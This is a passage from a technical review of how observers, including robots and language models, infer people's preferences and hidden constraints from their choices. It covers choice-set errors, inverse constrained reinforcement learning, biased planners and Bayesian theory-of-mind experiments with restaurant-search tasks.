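For the proof, call the person's choice c, and let G(C, c) be the true reward the robot earns after interpreting c as a choice from set C. If the real set is X and the robot assumes Y, then

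regret(X, Y) = G(X, c) − G(Y, c)

Swapping the sets reverses the sign:

regret(Y, X) = G(Y, c) − G(X, c) = −regret(X, Y)

Since both arrangements are equally likely, every loss has a matching gain and the average is zero. The same argument works for the change in entropy.

Swapping the sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error, so the theorem covers an equal mixture of the two. A2's results appear to be A1's with the sign reversed, because they match exactly in size, even in their standard deviations. The results for both classes illustrate the theorem but are not separate evidence for it.

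The first condition fails when the best option is unavailable to the person. If a value-seeking shopper swapped choice sets with the robot, the shopper would see both packets and usually switch to the dull one, so the two regrets would no longer cancel. The second condition is also doubtful outside a simulation. Robots commonly assume that people can do anything physically possible, so they are more likely to overestimate people's options than to underestimate them.

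Freedman and colleagues also tested a realistic error in a fifth gridworld. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took the word "goal" to mean the end. This ruled out a route that avoided the lava, so the person demonstrated a long route that crossed some. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the safer route. Overlooking that single route led to a regret of 0.666, almost three times the B2 average.

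### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean toward assuming a large choice set. Adding options makes B3 less likely, because the observer is less likely to leave out something the person rejected. It also makes A2 more likely, which had slightly negative regret in the experiment.

The case for this advice is weak. A2's average benefit of 0.04 is tiny compared with a standard deviation of 0.49, and a B3 error turned into a B2 error is still harmful. The robot watching the goal-biased person had already assumed a large set. More importantly, the program chose most of the sets at random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Whether a large set is a good assumption depends on how often people miss their best option, and a random draw doesn't show that.

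In the peanut shelf example, suppose 70% of shoppers want value, and a system buys one packet for each person it has seen choose the flashy one. It will buy the flashy packet if it assumes everyone saw both packets, and the dull one if it assumes they saw only the flashy one. When 5% of shoppers overlook the dull packet, 70% of those who chose the flashy packet prefer flashy packaging, so the first assumption works better. When half overlook it, only 42% do, and the second assumption works better. The two assumptions do equally well when about 31% of shoppers overlook the dull packet.

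*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice. In its example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are so difficult that the person's best attempt spills at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that thinks the person could have kept the cup upright will infer that they wanted to spill it.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot becomes overconfident if it assumes a person had more options than they did, and at worst it becomes certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes too few options, it becomes too cautious and at worst learns nothing. The proofs assume the person always takes the best available option. Each choice then either fits a possible reward or rules it out, and adding options can only rule out more rewards. Their result differs from Freedman and colleagues' average for A2 because the robot there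 allowed for imperfect choices.

A robot cannot rely on a person to demonstrate every option, because people trying to teach a task avoid bad demonstrations. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, the person can either tilt the cup or flip it over. With β at 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot will see the cup flipped even once in 50 demonstrations.

Their method instead builds a small choice set around what the person did. It adds altered versions of each demonstration, with random errors, fewer joystick inputs or less frequent changes of input. The person could probably have produced these versions, and most are worse than the real attempt. Like the gift tin, they show what the person managed to avoid. If the alternatives spill even more coffee, the robot can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

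Jonnavittula and Losey tested this method on simulated people with limits such as short sight or slow reactions, and then with ten students who taught a real robot arm three tasks. The method recovered the students' intended rewards more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the robot's resulting behavior had lower regret. But the experimenters had made the controls so awkward that students could not demonstrate what they wanted, which favors a method that assumes people have few options. The study does not show how the method would do with skilled users who spill coffee because they don't mind spilling it.

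### Leaving the choice set open

A system can assign probabilities to several possible sets instead of committing to a large or a small one, as the even-odds system does in the peanut example, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of options. With ten packets on the shelf, there are 512 sets that include the one the shopper bought. The system also needs a reason to consider some sets more likely than others. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, note that without any restriction on what people notice, every pattern of choices fits every preference, because an observer can always suppose that the person noticed only the thing they chose. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planning, with unnoticed options in place of a planner that ignores the reward. Economists have the same problem with purchase records, and Barseghyan,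 Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only a minimum size for each choice set.

An observer can be wrong about many aspects of how people choose, including which options they have. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for when such an error is harmless. Roughly, if the observer's model predicts from one reward the same behavior that the real person produces from another, the two rewards must be equivalent, for example by making the same plans best. An observer who assumes perfect choices fails this test with the peanut shopper, because a flash lover who sees both packets and a value seeker who sees only the flashy one will always buy the same packet. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that even a small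 error about how people behave can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model can still be worthwhile.

Attention can also be partial, so that a person sees both options but misses an important difference between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this in the comparisons that developers use to train language models, where people say which of two answers is better. The log-odds of choosing one answer over the other are

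log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give to it, and η is any habit or bias toward one answer. A near-even split can mean that the answers are equally good or that people missed a large difference. Xing proves that the choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and bias, however many there are.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people choose the better answer more often in every pair. But they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. The standard method, which assumes equal attention to every pair, then ranks B above A.

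Information other than the choice, such as response time, can help. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true differences. Each choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This was a test of eyesight rather than preference, so response times may be less informative about what people want.

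Another agent's behavior can also reveal a constraint. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, a 2026 benchmark, two simulated robots carry an object together, and one of them has a physical limit. An observer can infer that limit from any unusual movements the other robot makes to keep the object on course. The test then adds obstacles that call for movements the observer may not have seen, so copying the demonstrations is not enough.

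Freedman and colleagues suggested that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a related method. It looks for aspects of a task that vary widely between demonstrations and treats the variation as a sign that the person did not control them, perhaps because doing so was difficult. The robot then describes in words what it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the intended reward better than asking at random or only watching.

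This check could miss a lasting constraint, because such a constraint can make behavior more consistent. If a shopper buys the same flashy packet five times, the method would probably treat the preference for flashy packaging as well established. The robot would then have no reason to ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper peanuts.

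## Demonstrators who follow rules the observer is not told

An observer who already knew that the peanut shopper wanted value would instead conclude from five flashy purchases in a row that something was probably keeping the shopper from the cheaper packet, since they lose value on every trip. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns this kind of inference into a method. The observer knows the reward, sees demonstrations, and has to infer the rule that the demonstrator knew and followed.

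The main use for such methods is safety. Human drivers keep a larger gap behind trucks and slow down on crowded roads, and a self-driving car could learn these limits by watching people drive, without anyone writing the limits down.

### Finding the rule that best explains the paths

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Boltzmann rule to whole paths instead of single choices:

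P(path | F) = exp(β R(path)) / Z(F) if the path obeys the rule, and 0 if it doesn't

F is the set of things the rule forbids, and R(path) is the total reward along the path. Z(F) is the sum of exp(β R) over every path that F allows. Forbidding something leaves the top of the fraction unchanged for any path that avoids it, but makes Z(F) smaller, so the remaining paths become more likely. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out a path that somebody took. The method finds it as follows:

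1. Work out how likely each path would be if nothing were forbidden.
2. List the candidates. A candidate can be a place, an action or a feature, such as a type of ground.
3. Drop every candidate that appears in a demonstration, on the assumption that demonstrators never break the rule.
4. For each remaining candidate, add up the probability of all the paths that use it, and forbid the one with the largest total.
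5. Recalculate the path probabilities and repeat, stopping when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

The threshold is necessary because the rule that fits best always forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Adding constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the set chosen this way removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

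Suppose walkers cross a 3-by-3 grid from the left cell of the middle row to the right cell of the same row. They can move up, down or right, never revisit a cell, and lose 1 for each step, with β at 1. Nine routes are possible. The straight route takes two steps, and walkers should choose it 54% of the time if no cell is forbidden. But every demonstrated path goes up, along the top row and back down, a four-step route that walkers should choose only 7% of the time. Four cells are never visited, and forbidding any one of them would make the observed route more likely.

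| Forbidden cell | Probability of the route over the top |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Bottom left, or bottom right | 0.09 |
| Bottom middle | 0.10 |
| Center | 0.50 |

The method infers that the center is forbidden, because seven of the nine routes pass through it, including the straight one. Excluding those routes makes each demonstrated path almost seven times as likely, so the combined likelihood of three demonstrations rises more than 300-fold.

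The method then looks for a second constraint. Only the routes over the top and along the bottom remain, and forbidding any bottom cell raises the probability of the observed route from 0.50 to 1. That adds 0.69 to the average log-probability of a demonstrated path, well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used. But even if the bottom row were open, three walkers choosing at random between the two routes would all go over the top one time in eight, and the method would then report a constraint that doesn't exist. A single walker along the bottom row would prevent this.

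Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid. It recovered forbidden places, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for a goal on the right would hardly ever have made that move anyway. With fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold, it reported more false constraints.

Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly identified the obstacle but also marked three unobstructed cells as blocked. They had first estimated the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. Without that step, the observer would have had no evidence that the volunteers would have walked through the middle if the obstacle had not been there.

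### A benchmark with planted rules

Nobody knows exactly which rules real drivers follow, so recordings of traffic cannot show whether a method has found the right ones. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore set the rules themselves in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Five of their environments use simulated robots. In one, a two-legged "half-cheetah" earns reward for the distance it covers and can run backward more easily than forward, but it must not go more than 3 units behind the origin. In another, a cart balancing a pole earns ten times as much reward on the left as on the right, but it must not go too far left.

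Two more environments place a simulated car among vehicles recorded on German highways. In one, the car must stay below 40 meters per second, and in the other it must stay at least 20 meters from other vehicles. Liu and colleagues would have preferred stricter rules, but many recorded cars were already above 35 meters per second when a scenario began. When the required gap was 60 meters, the simulated car kept leaving the road to maintain it. They therefore chose rules that a program could follow, which may not be the rules the recorded drivers followed.

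Liu and colleagues produced demonstrations by training programs with a reward for progress and a penalty for breaking the rules, adjusting the size of the penalty until the programs mostly complied. They then discarded any run that still broke a rule. They also checked that each rule mattered by confirming that a program trained without it would break it to get more reward.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods that learn a rule from the demonstrations and train an imitator to obey it. GACL turns the learned rule into a penalty on the reward. BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the imitator's. MECL extends Scobee and Sastry's approach with a neural network. VICRL, their own method, learns a probability distribution over possible rules. The table shows how often each imitator broke the planted rule.

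| Environment | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Cart and pole | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Two-legged walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

A low violation rate can mean that the imitator did very little. GACL's walker never broke the rule, but it earned only 28 points, compared with 127 for MECL's. GACL also had the fewest violations on the highway, where its car often ran off the road. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the reward collected before any violation. By that measure, VICRL did best on three of the five robots, and no method was best everywhere.

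Neither measure shows whether the inferred rule is correct. Liu and colleagues tested this in four 7-by-7 grids by comparing each method's map of forbidden cells with the true map. Most methods trained imitators that closely matched the demonstrator but produced maps that were clearly wrong, usually because they marked too many cells as forbidden. These errors might never affect a robot that repeats the same task. In a motive-inference system, however, each wrongly forbidden cell is a false explanation of why the demonstrator stayed away, and it will lead to wrong predictions once the demonstrator has a reason to go there.

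### Forbidden or disliked

All these methods are given the reward. Without it, the observer would also have to work out whether the demonstrator avoids a place because of a rule or because they dislike it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two routes to the same destination. Suppose one crosses a lawn and is worth 10 to a walker who doesn't mind grass, while the other goes around it and is worth 9. The walker always goes around. A sign may forbid walking on the grass, or the walker may dislike grass enough to lower the value of crossing by 1.5, to 8.5. Both explanations fit every walk, so observing more walks would not distinguish them.

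The two explanations make different predictions if roadworks reduce the value of going around to 8. A walker who dislikes grass will now cross the lawn, because crossing is worth 8.5, while a walker obeying the sign will still go around. Removing the sign would also show which explanation is right, since only a walker who had been obeying it would start to cross.

In any one task, a rule and a dislike can produce the same behavior. Someone who maximizes a reward r while keeping a cost c within a limit behaves like someone who maximizes r − λc, for a suitable number λ (lambda). A dislike has the same λ in every task, but a rule's λ changes to whatever keeps the person within the limit. In the lawn example, λ has to be above 1 before the roadworks and above 2 afterwards. An observer can look for a λ that rises with the temptation. This test can rule out a mild dislike, but never one stronger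 than every temptation the observer has seen.

Liu and colleagues' survey describes several methods that infer the reward and the rule together. These methods get a definite answer by adding assumptions, for example that both are weighted sums of features the designer has chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer also needs added assumptions to separate reward from planning.

### Different goals under one rule

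A rule often applies to many tasks. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, and use the fact that tasks share rules to infer fewer false constraints. A robot going to one goal may never enter a certain cell just because the cell isn't on the way. A wall is much more likely if robots going to ten different goals all avoid the cell, including some that would have saved time by entering it. A single path through the cell shows that it is open.

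Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrators knew where the walls were, but the simulator let a robot pass through them with a penalty, so the learner had to infer the walls from the demonstrators' paths. The learner knew the reward for each of the ten tasks, which each involved reaching a different cell at the far side. From demonstrations of one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate map from each task and then combining the ten maps also failed. The learner recovered the maze approximately when it had to find one set of walls that fitted all ten tasks at once.

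Recovering the rule exactly requires much more. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible if there are as many different demonstrators as combinations of a place and an action. All of them must plan perfectly and give up some reward because of the rule, and none can behave like a mixture of the others. Even the 3-by-3 grid with three possible moves would need 27 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and prove instead that with enough tasks of the same kind, a learner can be about as safe and successful as the demonstrators on new ones. That is a reasonable aim for a kitchen robot, but a learner that achieves it may still be wrong about what the demonstrators were avoiding.

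The same idea helps when the rewards are unknown, if people's tastes differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a sign forbids walking on the lawn, and that 20% of people dislike grass enough to go around it anyway. Seeing one person go around the lawn raises the probability of a sign to 83%. If two more people do the same, the probability rises to 99%. If the first person instead repeats the walk twice, it stays at 83%, because a person who dislikes grass today will dislike it tomorrow. But the calculation assumes people's dislikes are independent. If the lawn is muddy and everyone hates mud, all three will go around it even without a sign.

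Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use differences in taste in this way. Their method, MOCI, receives paths from several types of walker without being told which type produced which path. It infers the places forbidden to everyone and, for each type, how much they value each kind of ground. To do so, it repeats three steps:

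1. Estimate the probability that each path came from each type of walker.
2. Adjust each type's tastes to fit the paths that probably came from it.
3. Forbid an unvisited cell if doing so makes the whole set of paths sufficiently more likely.

The main test used 20 paths across a 5-by-5 grid, ten from walkers that prefer grass and ten from walkers that prefer rocks. Water was forbidden to both. MOCI's map of forbidden cells had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that do not learn preferences. If a map marks each cell as either open or forbidden, one wrong cell out of 25 adds 0.04 to the error. MOCI's error is therefore equivalent to less than one wrong cell on average, while an error of 0.25 is equivalent to about six.

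Separating the two types of walker contributed little to this improvement. In a further test with 50 sets of paths, Shah and colleagues made MOCI treat all the walkers as a single type. The error was 0.027, against 0.023 with two types, and it varied by more than 0.03 from one set to another. With two types, MOCI found 96% of the forbidden cells, and 87% of the cells it reported were forbidden. The cells it reported wrongly were ones that no walker had happened to visit.

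The test also doesn't show that MOCI can distinguish a rule from a dislike. Shah and colleagues treat a negative value for water as correct for both types, so the walkers in this grid dislike the cells they are forbidden to enter. A harder test would include one kind of ground that everybody dislikes but may enter, and another that everybody would enjoy but may not enter. Shah and colleagues do warn that if the threshold is too low, the method can mistake an open cell that walkers merely dislike for a wall.

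### When the demonstrator also plans badly

According to Scobee and Sastry, an earlier method by Chou and colleagues assumes that if a demonstrator could have earned more reward by going somewhere and didn't, an unknown constraint must have stopped them. But someone who plans badly will also miss rewards that nothing prevented them from getting. In the 3-by-3 grid, a walker who always goes over the top out of habit produces the same paths as one who faces a wall in the center, so a method that assumes competence will infer a wall even when there is none.

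*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer that assumes good planning has to explain the missed deadline another way. If it knows the student wanted to finish on time, it will look for something that kept them from working sooner. If it doesn't know the student's goal, it may decide that they enjoy working through the night.

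Random slips can cause the opposite error. Scobee and Sastry's method drops any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates, so one accidental step into a forbidden cell makes the method treat that cell as open. In the 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, adding random actions that broke the planted rule made imitators break it more often. When Kim and colleagues added random errors to their demonstrators' movements, they no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, although the resulting robot was as safe as the demonstrators and earned more reward.

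One response is to learn how the demonstrator plans. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this on twelve simulated demonstrators moving through 14-by-14 grids. One planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged how likely they were to slip, or overvalued immediate rewards. Half of the twelve also made random errors.

They compared two ways of learning the planner with a neural network. The first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used the learned planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second used none of the demonstrators' true rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate perfect planning, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on each inferred reward.

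| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes good planning | Network, assumes good planning | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Looks only a few steps ahead | 87.5% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 8.7% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
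| Fails to foresee temptation, with random errors | 47.7% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the networks were only approximate planners, which hurt their performance a lot. An exact planner that assumed good planning beat both learned planners on all six demonstrators who made no random errors, five of whom were biased. It failed badly on some of the demonstrators who made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what they know about human biases.

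When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on perfect planning, the score of the version without known rewards fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, but it predicted behavior better. For the demonstrator who planned perfectly, it got 72% of moves right in grids with rearranged walls without this training, compared with 64% with it. The inferred planner and reward together fitted the behavior, but the reward was useless. A test that scored only predictions would have wrongly ranked this version above the one with the initial training.

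Bad planning can even help an observer who understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They varied the strength of each and gave the observer the correct model of how the agent planned. The observer used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible rewards. In 20 randomly generated environments, every kind except a distorted response to gains and losses had some setting that made the true reward easier to identify than perfect rationality did.

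Perfect planners with different goals often do the same thing. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they care about speed, so an observer can infer the preference from whether the driver makes that mistake.

The benefit depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as prone to random errors can be worse than keeping the prior. But the model doesn't have to be exact, since an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed random errors.

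Suppose the party guest can stay past the last train, but will then have a long and unpleasant walk home. Guests who plan well leave at eleven whether or not they are having fun, so an early departure leaves the probability that they dislike the party at 30%. Short-sighted guests don't think about the walk and decide when to leave as if there were no last train, so an early departure should raise that probability to 76%. The same figure was a mistake for the guest who had a train to catch. An observer who wrongly assumes that a short-sighted guest plans well will stay at 30%, and if the guest is still there at midnight, may conclude that somebody has offered them a lift.

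## The same walk past an open or a closed restaurant

People often learn of a constraint only after setting out, like the party guest who walks to the station, finds no train and comes back. An observer then has to work out what the person believed at each point, because the person changes course when that belief changes. Psychologists call reasoning about beliefs and desires theory of mind, and several tests of it use an agent looking for lunch.

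### Food trucks on a campus

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 people animations of a student leaving an office to find a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to eat Korean food.

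People judged that the student liked Mexican food best, although the scene contains no Mexican truck. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that the student hoped for something better. Turning back on seeing the Lebanese truck shows that the student wasn't hoping for Lebanese food. The student must therefore have wanted the Mexican truck and thought it was behind the building.

Baker and colleagues built a model called BToM that makes the same inference by inverse planning. It compares many combinations of a desire, meaning a reward for each truck, and a starting belief about what is in the far spot. For each combination, a planner computes how the student should walk, given that every step carries a small penalty and that the belief changes once the far spot comes into view. The Boltzmann rule turns these plans into a probability for each move, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability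 of each combination given the observed walk.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared BToM with three simpler models. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is from a second experiment, in which people had to infer where three food carts were.

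| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | .91 | .78 | .91 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | .72 | −.02 | .63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | .75 | .10 | .46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | .62 | .77 | .61 |

The model that assumes the student has full knowledge cannot explain why anyone would walk to a truck and then reject it. The movement model matched people's belief ratings about as well as BToM did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about plans. But it did worst at matching their desire ratings, even though Baker and colleagues had fitted its weights to people's answers.

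The .91 correlation for desires covers 73 animations, but these fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. The animations therefore provide fewer than 73 distinct cases. BToM did not predict the small differences within types. The 2011 paper reported similar correlations, .90 and .76, but both papers describe 78 animations and 16 raters. They probably analyze the same ratings, so the second paper is not a replication of the first.

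In the second experiment, people knew that the walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian. They could not see which cart was where, or whether the Afghan and Burmese carts were open. One walker saw the cart in the north, went to look at the one in the west, and returned to the north. People overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. With the carts in those places, returning north only makes sense if the Afghan cart was closed, so the walk also reveals a constraint the observer could not see.

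These experiments have no ground truth about desires. Baker and colleagues made the animations by combining starting points, routes and layouts, without first assigning the student a favorite truck. Five of the 78 walks made no sense under any belief or desire. The correlations show that BToM's inferences about such walks resemble people's, but they don't show that either are right about what a real student wants.

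### Why a closed restaurant changes the inference

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) adapts the food-truck task into text for language models. An agent starts in a room from which it can see only a Chinese restaurant. From the next room it can also see a Mexican restaurant, and from the third a Japanese one. The agent walks to the third room, turns back and eats Chinese food. The Chinese and Mexican restaurants are open in both conditions, which differ only in whether the Japanese restaurant is open.

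If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk shows a clear order of preference. The agent passed the Chinese restaurant to look for something better, which couldn't have been Mexican food because that was available. It must have wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food second. If the Japanese restaurant is open, no fixed order explains the walk. An agent that preferred Japanese or Mexican food would have gone on, and one that preferred Chinese food would not have passed the Chinese restaurant. The agent may be indifferent, undecided or moving at random.

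Some invented numbers show the size of the change. Suppose seven explanations are equally likely: the six possible orders of preference, and random movement. The agent makes two choices, first to walk past the Chinese restaurant and then to turn back. An agent with preferences picks the option that suits them 95% of the time, and a random agent picks each option half the time.

If the Japanese restaurant is closed, an agent that prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican takes the observed walk with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. An agent with any of the other five preference orders must make one mistake to take that walk, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05. The random agent takes the walk with probability 0.25. If the restaurant is open, the agent that prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican must also make a mistake to take the walk.

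| What the observer assumes | Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | Moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and the agent found out in the third room | 65% | 18% |
| Open | 9% | 47% |
| Closed, and the agent knew from the start | 9% | 47% |

The last row shows that the observer has to account for the closure and also keep track of when the agent learned of it. An agent that already knew the Japanese restaurant was closed would have had no reason to walk toward it, so the detour would look like a mistake again.

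### How LAIP divides the work

Gelpí and colleagues' method, LLM-augmented inverse planning or LAIP, uses a language model for the parts of inverse planning that designers usually write by hand. It works as follows:

1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the agent likes and gives each a prior probability.
2. At each step, it receives the agent's position and what the agent can see from there. For each hypothesis in turn, it reasons about what an agent with those tastes would do next and gives a probability for each possible move.
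3. The agent moves.
4. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses that made this move likely and lowers the others. The results become the priors for the next step.

In the full version, an ordinary program does the arithmetic in step 4. The language model only has to predict what an agent with known tastes would do, which is usually easier than inferring what the agent wants.

Unlike BToM, this method doesn't require anyone to list the possible desires or write a planner, but it needs many more requests to the language model. With 20 hypotheses and a separate request for each at every move, a walk of four moves takes 80 requests. The hypotheses may also leave out the true motive, in which case Bayes' rule can only rank wrong ones.

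### What GPT-4o did with a stated closure

In Study 1, Gelpí and colleagues ran each method ten times per condition with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. All methods started from the same 20 hypotheses, each with a probability of 5%. The plain prompt asked only for the new probabilities. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for all the reasoning in one answer. ReAct and Reflexion are general methods in which a model reasons in several rounds or reviews its earlier answers.

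The table shows the final probability of the right order when the Japanese restaurant was closed. When the restaurant was open, Gelpí and colleagues counted three hypotheses as reasonable: the agent chooses at random, wavers between Chinese and Japanese food, or takes whatever is convenient.

| Method | Closed: right order | Open: three reasonable hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 15% |
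| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Single chain-of-thought prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Plain prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |

With the restaurant closed, three of the five methods gave the right answer a lower probability after the walk than before it. ReAct and Reflexion raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it ended up eating. Inferring that the agent wanted the meal it settled for is a form of correspondence bias.

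GPT-4o's prompt specified which restaurants were visible from which rooms, that restaurants were sometimes closed, and that nobody could eat at a closed one. At each step, it also listed the restaurants in view and whether they were open. GPT-4o therefore had the information about the closure in the third room, at the same time as the agent and before the agent turned back, but failed to use this constraint.

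The open restaurant serves as a comparison, like the party guests who were free to stay. LAIP gave the order Japanese, Chinese, Mexican 48.4% in one condition and 0.3% in the other. The plain prompt gave it 1.2% and 1.9% respectively, a small change in the wrong direction.

The standard for judging answers is less certain in the open condition. An agent that takes whatever is convenient would probably have stopped at the Chinese restaurant, so that hypothesis, one of the three "reasonable" ones, fits the walk poorly.

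Study 2 tested seven language models on ten walks, using a Bayesian program's answers as the standard. The program assumes that the agent moves at random 1% of the time and initially thinks each restaurant is 95% likely to be open. The table gives the correlations between the program's answers and those of five of the models.

| Language model | LAIP, program does the arithmetic | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | All LAIP steps in one prompt | General chain of thought | Plain prompt |
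|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .94 | .97 | .80 | .26 | .22 |
| GPT-4o mini | .96 | .92 | .61 | −.03 | −.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | .74 | .52 | .13 | −.09 | −.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | −.02 | .17 | −.21 | −.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | .55 | .30 | .04 | .04 | −.11 |

GPT-4o mini went from −.10 to .96 without further training. It could already predict what an agent with given tastes would do in each room, but did not use this ability when asked directly what the agent wanted. A general instruction to think step by step hardly helped. Naming the steps in a single prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a lot and the other three models much less. Those three also did worse when they had to do the arithmetic themselves.

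Gelpí and colleagues suggest that LAIP's answers match human intuitions, but they did not test people on this task. They rely instead on a similar Bayesian model that matched people's judgments in the food-truck experiment. Their results better support the conclusion that LAIP approximates Bayesian reasoning about agents that plan well. None of the ten walks came from an agent that had a planted preference and tended to plan badly.

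### From restaurants to open-ended choices

In Study 3, the agent did have planted preferences. Carol has to book a restaurant for a surprise party and tries to work out from four meals what her coworker Alice likes. Gemma 2, a language model from Google, plays Alice. In three of the four scenes, circumstances keep Alice from eating a favorite food. In one of these, the two are in a small town with only fast food, coffee and donuts, and in another Alice is ill and needs something plain. In the remaining scene, Alice chooses Thai food.

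Alice's choices are free text, so they rarely match a move on a fixed list. LAIP has the language model predict six possible choices, then weights each prediction by how similar its wording is to what Alice did. LAIP ended up giving a 37% probability to Thai or Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences. The plain prompt treated the small town and the illness as evidence of taste, so it gave Thai or Indian food less than 5% and put 62% on comfort food, cheap filling meals or simple home cooking.

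This is one story with four scenes, so it illustrates the method more than it measures it. Carol also never books the restaurant, so the story doesn't show whether a system that makes the right attribution would use it in a later decision.

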